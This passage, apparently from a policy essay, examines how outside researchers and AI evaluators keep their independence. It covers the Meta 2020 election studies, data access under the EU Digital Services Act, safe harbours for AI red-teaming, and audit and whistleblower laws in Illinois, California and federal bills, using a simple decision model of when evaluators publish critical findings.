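- The company could object on privacy or legal grounds, but it did not have to approve the papers, as the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) reported at the start.

The project also appointed an observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. The project's terms gave the academics far more control over publication than OpenAI's testers had under the contracts it released in 2025, which required the company's written approval.

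The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Three reported experiments that changed people's feeds for about three months around the election.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on attitudes and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, without the usual ranking algorithm | More political and more untrustworthy content | No significant change in polarization |
| No reshared posts | Less political news | No significant change in polarization, but less political knowledge |
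| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | About a third less of this content | No significant change in polarization |

These results count against the idea that a simple change to the feed would quickly make Americans less divided. They are weaker evidence about the effects of social media over many years. Michael Wagner thought researchers were probably least likely to see polarization fall during an election. The experiments also left most people's feeds unchanged, so they could not show what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's at once.

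### Why the observer called it "independence by permission"

Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics involved had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but wrote in *Science* that they had "independence by permission" and were not a model for future work.

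Meta did not let the academics it worked with invent new versions of the feed, so they could not test the changes they thought most likely to help. They also never held the raw data on individual users. They checked code and could watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but could not explore the data freely on their own computers.

Former Meta employees told Michael Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. In one incident consistent with this, an academic team wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and explained that another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had held back or the two sides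 had misunderstood each other.

According to the Columbia Journalism Review, several of the academics and Michael Wagner said Meta had provided nearly all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Both accounts can be true, because researchers can only request data they know about.

Meta also influenced which papers came out first. The project planned 17, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Michael Wagner were probably the least likely to find large effects. There were good reasons for this order, since experiments are easier to analyse and can show cause and effect. The academics agreed to it, but as a result the project's first headlines were largely reassuring for Meta.

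Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, then said the papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Michael Wagner told Hendrix that no serious researcher had claimed they did, and *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back when the academics protested.

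Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that researchers have judged benefits and harms by different standards. In one of the election studies, people who stopped using the platform were an estimated 2.6% less likely to vote for Trump. The p-value was 0.015, below the usual limit of 0.05, but it rose to 0.076 after the team corrected for the many outcomes it tested. Meta's researchers had used the usual limit when they reported that Facebook increased voter turnout, and a looser limit of 0.1 when they reported that it improved well-being. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the election team was probably right to be strict. But anyone comparing these studies will see benefits that had to pass an easier test than the harms.

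### Emergency changes during the experiment

The most serious dispute concerns the chronological feed experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It compared people who saw the newest posts first with a control group that kept Facebook's usual ranking algorithm. The control group's feed changed during the study.

The original paper found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.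 The emergency changes might therefore explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. Suppose the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's total by 24% from election day onwards and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, by a rough calculation, the algorithmic feed would have averaged about 68 units, which is 32% less than the chronological feed instead of 41% less.

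The two teams measured untrustworthy content differently, so this is only an illustration. Bagchi and colleagues also note that their study period did not exactly match the experiment's, and that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden some of the effect of the changes. They did not measure polarization, so their results don't overturn the finding that the chronological feed left it largely unchanged.

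The original authors replied in a letter to *Science*. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. According to *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a Slashdot repost of a newspaper report, Meta and the academics said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, and Meta said it had been transparent with them about the changes. The journal did not think the paper needed a correction. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

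The reply deals with censorship, which was not the main problem. Readers who know that another algorithm might give different results still don't know that this one changed halfway through the study. Meta had a good reason for the changes, which were meant to limit false claims during a disputed election. They still affected the findings, even without anyone at Meta editing the paper. The academics had committed to a plan in advance, but Meta had not committed to keeping its product the same or recording each change.

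### A legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts, through an API | Content moderation records, results of tests on new features |
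| Who may apply | Researchers who meet the conditions, including at nonprofits | Researchers at a research organisation, after vetting |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland |

Applicants for internal data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, and request only the data they need. The law also requires them to promise to publish their results free of charge, whereas AI evaluators usually have to negotiate for the right to publish.

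Once the regulator has approved an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request". The platform can't refuse just because it expects criticism. It has 15 days to ask for a change, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the researcher's need, and the regulator decides. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, a platform in Ireland can also seek mediation or challenge the request in court.

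The law firm Matheson notes that researchers can still lose access at any time if they break the terms. But the regulator makes that decision, and must find that the researcher no longer meets the legal conditions.

The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and they took effect that October. They set deadlines, require platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, and list types of data that researchers may request. These include the results of tests on new features before launch, which are the law's closest parallel to access to an unreleased AI model.

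### The first year

Respondents to the Irish survey expected to submit 448 applications within six months of the launch. Regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the launch, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The survey was only a rough guide to demand, but the shortfall is large. Citing a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that regulators had approved no applications by 16 September.

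*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the team's rejected application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the portal opened, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process. In February 2026 they heard that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they were university researchers because their documents were in a language the Irish regulator could not accept.

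Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application. They also think access to such sensitive data should be hard to get. But they advise involving a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and many researchers don't have that much help. A demanding procedure can create its own selection effect in favour of well-funded institutions, even though the regulator doesn't benefit from mild findings.

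Platforms have more discretion over access to public data, and researchers have had mixed results. Of the 27 people in the Irish survey who had used platforms' own access programmes, two had received all the data they requested, 16 had received some and nine had received none. When Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers, most of those who had applied to platforms under the new law had been rejected or were still waiting. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that even successful applicants face gaps in the data and limits on what they may publish.

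The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual global turnover for breaking the law. It has accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X's duty to provide this access began in August 2023, so researchers may have waited almost three and a half years by the time X fully complies.

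So far, the right has mainly meant that researchers must satisfy a regulator instead of persuading a company. That helps critics whom the company would never have approved, but it has not yet produced any findings. It is too early to call the right a failure, because regulators are still writing guidance and a few approved requests could make later ones much easier.

### What AI evaluators can use

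A right modelled on Article 40 would be too slow for pre-release testing. Regulators have 80 working days to decide on an application, while some AI evaluators have had less than a week with a model. A regulator would have to approve evaluators in advance so that they could start as soon as a model was ready. The requirement that researchers be commercially independent might also exclude Apollo Research, which charges the developers it evaluates, though METR would have a better chance of qualifying.

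The risks of sharing are different too. User data can expose people who never agreed to take part in a study. Researchers can reduce this risk by removing names or combining records, though that makes the data less useful. Sharing an unreleased model creates a security risk instead, and evaluators can't remove the model's dangerous abilities first because those are what they need to test. But a single success rate usually reveals nothing about anyone's private life. Records of how people use a model carry both privacy and security risks.

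The election studies suggest some terms that an evaluator could ask for now, in addition to control over its text.

| Problem in the election studies | Term for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Meta changed the feed during the experiment. | The developer keeps the tested model and its safeguards fixed, or gives the evaluator a dated list of changes to publish. |
| The academics didn't know what other data existed. | The developer provides a list of relevant records and internal tests at the start. |
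| Meta ruled out new versions of the feed. | The report lists the experiments that the developer refused. |
| Meta guided the order of the papers. | The evaluator decides what to publish first. |

The list of records may be the hardest to get right. The EU rules already require platforms to publish data catalogues, but Bruns describes those published so far as superficial. An evaluator could check a developer's list by separately asking several employees which records they would want if they were investigating the same question. A second source of data would also help, as it did with Facebook's missing users.

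Article 40 of the Digital Services Act may soon apply directly to a frontier developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and the duties that come with designation begin four months later. Researchers could then request internal OpenAI data about the service's risks in the EU, perhaps including pre-launch tests of features. They would probably struggle to get access to an unreleased model, because the law covers the service and the data OpenAI holds about it. The law also doesn't give testers general protection from lawsuits or account suspensions.

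## Protecting critical reporting by law

A contract protects only an evaluator with enough bargaining power to get one, and usually only until it expires. A law or public commitment can also protect people the developer would never have invited. In the decision model, an evaluator publishes a finding worth B if B is greater than pV, where p is the added chance of losing access and V is the value of that access. To encourage publication, lawmakers can lower p, reduce how much of V one developer can take away, or make silence worse for the evaluator. The laws passed so far mostly do not change p, and one may increase V.

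### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) focuses on researchers who test public models without an invitation. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited tests for most sensitive flaws, and companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Suspended researchers also lost access to the model for any other work that relied on it.

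The paper proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

A company can silence a critic by breaking either its promise not to sue or its promise not to close accounts, even if it keeps the other. A university with good lawyers may be able to survive a lawsuit but can't reopen a closed account, while a hobbyist may find another way to use the model but probably can't afford a lawyer.

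Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had delayed studies, chosen tamer tests or shared their results only with close contacts. These observations came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so they show that the fear exists but not how common it is.

Account closures are harder to prevent with a promise, because companies close so many accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Most of the banned users were presumably not researchers, but a company that closes accounts at this rate could easily shut out a critic by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts in advance, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The first option would probably work faster, but researchers without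 a well-known institution might struggle to get approval.

### What companies have adopted

*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a post on AI as Normal Technology by supporters of such a safe harbor, reports that by 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta offered some legal protection for security research. Most such protections covered traditional security problems, such as account break-ins, but not tests of whether a model gives dangerous or biased answers. Cohere's and OpenAI's protections went beyond these traditional problems. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could decide whether to protect a researcher whose report embarrassed them.

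*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief drew on the 2024 study, so it provides little evidence about recent changes. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and still found large differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were.

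HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has published an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that companies can adopt. An adopter commits to take no legal action over good-faith AI research and to exempt that research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". The exemption should remove the usual ground for closing a researcher's account. But it applies only to research reported to the adopting company while its programme is active, and the company can end the programme.

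CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI selects the members of its tester network and assigns their work, and some members may do as little as five to ten hours a year. This gives it a lot of room to favour less critical testers, even if it never punishes anyone.

The most explicit promise against retaliation is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing their released models or publishing the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Closing a critic's account would seem to be technical retaliation, but a company might still be free to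 choose a different evaluator for its next model.

Criminals can also abuse safe harbours by claiming to be researchers. Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established good practice, and would preserve liability for real harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, but the Illinois and California laws described below don't contain any.

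Even a perfect safe harbour would mainly help people who test public models, because an evaluator would still need the developer's invitation to test an unreleased one.

### Laws on outside auditors

Illinois goes furthest of the American states and will require audits from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. The table compares Illinois's law with three other approaches.

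| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use an outsider? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, with closer oversight of the largest | Yes if they sign, with exceptions |
| Who picks the evaluator? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, which must choose a licensed one if it is among the largest | The developer |
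| Must anyone publish the findings? | Yes, with redactions | No | Yes, with redactions | Only a summary of the developer's own report, where needed to manage risk |
| Can the developer replace a critic? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but officials will already have the critic's assessments | Yes |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits auditing fees that depend on the result. The auditor gets all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

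The law doesn't prevent a developer from replacing its auditor the following year. The state may not learn what the replaced auditor wanted to say, because the law lets developers redact even the copies they send to officials.

The audit is also narrower than an evaluation by METR or Apollo Research. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The law doesn't require new tests of the model. A company with a weak framework could pass easily, and evaluators who test its models would depend on permission as much as before.

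Under this law, a developer that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered. Only the state attorney general can sue under the law, so an auditor who loses a client for being critical has no claim.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a similar annual audit. It would also require continuing assessment of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Such a developer would have to choose an assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce.

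The assessor would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer could still replace a critical assessor, but only after officials had read the criticism. Officials could also order another assessment to check the findings, which would make a lenient replacement less useful to the developer.

The bill would also make it risky for assessors to withhold criticism. The lead assessor would have to certify that the report omitted no material information and describe any important limits on access. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer failed to carry out. If an official thought the developer had redacted too much from the public version, the Commerce Department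 would decide the matter within 30 days, reviewing the unredacted text if necessary.

The assessor would be immune from most lawsuits arising from a catastrophe. This immunity protects an assessor that misses a danger, but it doesn't seem to cover a developer's lawsuit claiming that a critical report revealed its secrets. An evaluator worried about retaliation would need protection from that kind of lawsuit.

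The bill went to House committees on 23 July and was still pending there when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded its status. It would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That could end Illinois's audits before it is clear whether they work.

California will designate qualified evaluators as independent verification organisations. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) states that no developer has to hire one. The designation could still help a critical evaluator find other clients, because a developer that stops hiring the evaluator can't revoke its designation. Designated evaluators must report annually on their methods, funding and governance, but not on their findings.

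California also makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from AI. Kalkar and colleagues describe a Connecticut pilot that similarly gives verified companies support in civil cases. Both rules could encourage companies to submit to assessment, but by making a favourable report more valuable, they also give companies another reason to look for a lenient assessor.

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice agrees to have qualified outsiders evaluate its riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators despite searching early. The company chooses the evaluators. A strict definition of "qualified" could leave it with few or no candidates.

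None of these four approaches directly restricts a developer from replacing a critical evaluator. One possible rule comes from financial auditing, where American listed companies must tell the SEC when they dismiss their auditor and report any recent disagreements with it. A stronger rule would appoint AI auditors for several years, or have someone other than the developer choose them. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund that would pay for a separate panel, chosen by the fund's administrator, to review disputed findings. A developer would then gain less from finding a lenient auditor, because the panel could contradict the auditor's findings.

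### Employees who help evaluators

Evaluators also need information from people who work for the developer. Illinois law forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. It covers reports to state officials, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to outside auditors or evaluators.

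Suppose an engineer knows that a monitor was off for nine days, contrary to the company's published framework. From 2028, the law would protect the engineer for telling the Illinois attorney general. Telling METR or Apollo Research would carry no clear protection under this section, and neither would the staff contacts at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals. Telling a government tester might be safer, because a CAISI employee could count as a federal authority.

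The law also protects only fairly serious disclosures. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has broken the law. But evaluators often need more mundane information, such as a hint that a dataset is incomplete.

Illinois and California both require large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting process and to give the employee who made the report monthly updates. An internal process may get a problem fixed, but the public won't necessarily hear about it. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). At the federal level, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a whistleblower section in a June draft. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act, introduced the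 next month, lists none.

Trade secret law limits protection further. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity usually doesn't cover revealing a secret to an independent evaluator, who is rarely an official or a lawyer. Even a report to an official could fall outside the immunity if the dangerous practice it describes is legal.

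Legislators could add appointed evaluators to the list of people to whom employees may disclose information, as long as the evaluators are bound to confidentiality. The developer's secrets would then reach only people it had already agreed to give access. The law could limit this right to information relevant to the evaluation, since companies might object that employees would otherwise use it to pass on unrelated secrets.

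### Putting the measures into the decision model

This example shows why some of these protections would not change an evaluator's decision. An evaluator has a finding worth 4 and future access worth 90. Publishing adds a 5% chance of losing that access and carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit with a loss of 100. The expected loss is 4.5 + 1 = 5.5, which is more than the finding is worth, so the evaluator stays silent. Each row below makes a separate change to this starting point, and all the numbers are invented.

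| Measure | What it changes | Expected cost of publishing | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 5.5 | 0 | Silence |
| Promise not to sue | Removes the legal risk | 4.5 | 0 | Silence |
| Promise not to sue or close accounts, which supply a third of V | Also reduces the access at risk to 60 | 3 | 0 | Publish |
| Annual audits, with the developer choosing the auditor | Makes future rounds more certain, raising δ to 0.95 and V to 190 | 10.5 | 0 | Silence |
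| Guaranteed access for the next two rounds | Reduces the access at risk to 72.9 | 4.6 | 0 | Silence |
| Penalty of 200 for omitting a finding, with a 1% chance of discovery | Makes silence costly | 5.5 | 2 | Publish |

The fourth row is the most worrying for Illinois. An annual audit requirement turns uncertain projects into steady work, so an auditor has more to lose by annoying the developer. But other developers will need auditors too, which should reduce how much of an auditor's work any one developer can take away. Which effect is larger will depend on how many auditors and developers there are, and on whether other developers avoid auditors with a reputation for being difficult.

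Measures can also work together. Two guaranteed rounds alone are not quite enough to get the evaluator to publish, but adding a promise not to sue reduces the expected loss from publishing to 3.6, which is low enough.

The penalty in the last row works only if someone might discover the omission. It also does little to prevent softening, because a report can state every material fact in reassuring language.

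Protection for employees increases the number of findings the evaluator can make and reduces employees' risk of losing their jobs for helping. It does not directly change any of the evaluator's terms.

### Would compulsory access make evaluations worse?

Companies usually want something from the work of evaluators they invite, but they may give evaluators admitted under a law only what that law requires. The Hugging Face investigation benefited from repeated visits and forthcoming staff, but no law can force an engineer to mention a useful dataset that nobody has asked for. Legislators can at least make obstruction visible. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid evaluation result, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

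Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into box-ticking. That danger is greatest where the auditor only compares a company's conduct with its own written policies, as in Illinois. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) add that the Illinois law relies on a profession that doesn't exist yet (*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). If few qualified auditors are available in 2028, companies may hire generalists who can check paperwork but can't tell whether a monitor works. Or the shortage may give the few experts more leverage, since a developer that drops one will struggle to find another.

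Leaks are a reasonable concern too, because the law may require a company to admit an auditor it would never have trusted with its secrets. Illinois lets developers keep documents on their premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These rules protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes may find it hard to defend a disputed criticism. The state also exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that officials hold. That makes leaks less likely but prevents journalists from checking whether an auditor softened its conclusions.

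Industry's position is mixed. Malackowski and Malackowski note that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June federal draft. Companies may accept audits more readily when they can choose the auditor.

Taking that choice away from companies would give governments more power. The FRONTIER Act would let an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary grant assessors' licences and revoke them, including when new technology has made an assessor's methods obsolete. That ground leaves room for judgement in a field that changes every few months. California's procedures must consider conduct that calls an evaluator's "integrity, objectivity, or competence" into question, and a hostile official could apply this to almost any controversial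 report.

A licence is also worth more than any single client. An assessor with five developer clients, each worth 36, would lose 180 if it lost its licence. A 3% chance of losing the licence over an unwelcome finding is an expected loss of 5.4, enough to make the assessor suppress a finding worth 4 even if every developer behaves perfectly. The Commerce Department publicly celebrated American models' lead over DeepSeek's and might not welcome a report that a leading American model was dangerous.

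The FRONTIER Act gives assessors some protection by calling for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. Legislators could also let an assessor continue working while it appeals a revocation. If they required published reasons for revoking a licence, an official who wanted to get rid of a critic would have to defend the decision in public. To prevent developers from picking a friendly assessor, legislators could have one body decide who is qualified and another choose an assessor at random from the qualified list.
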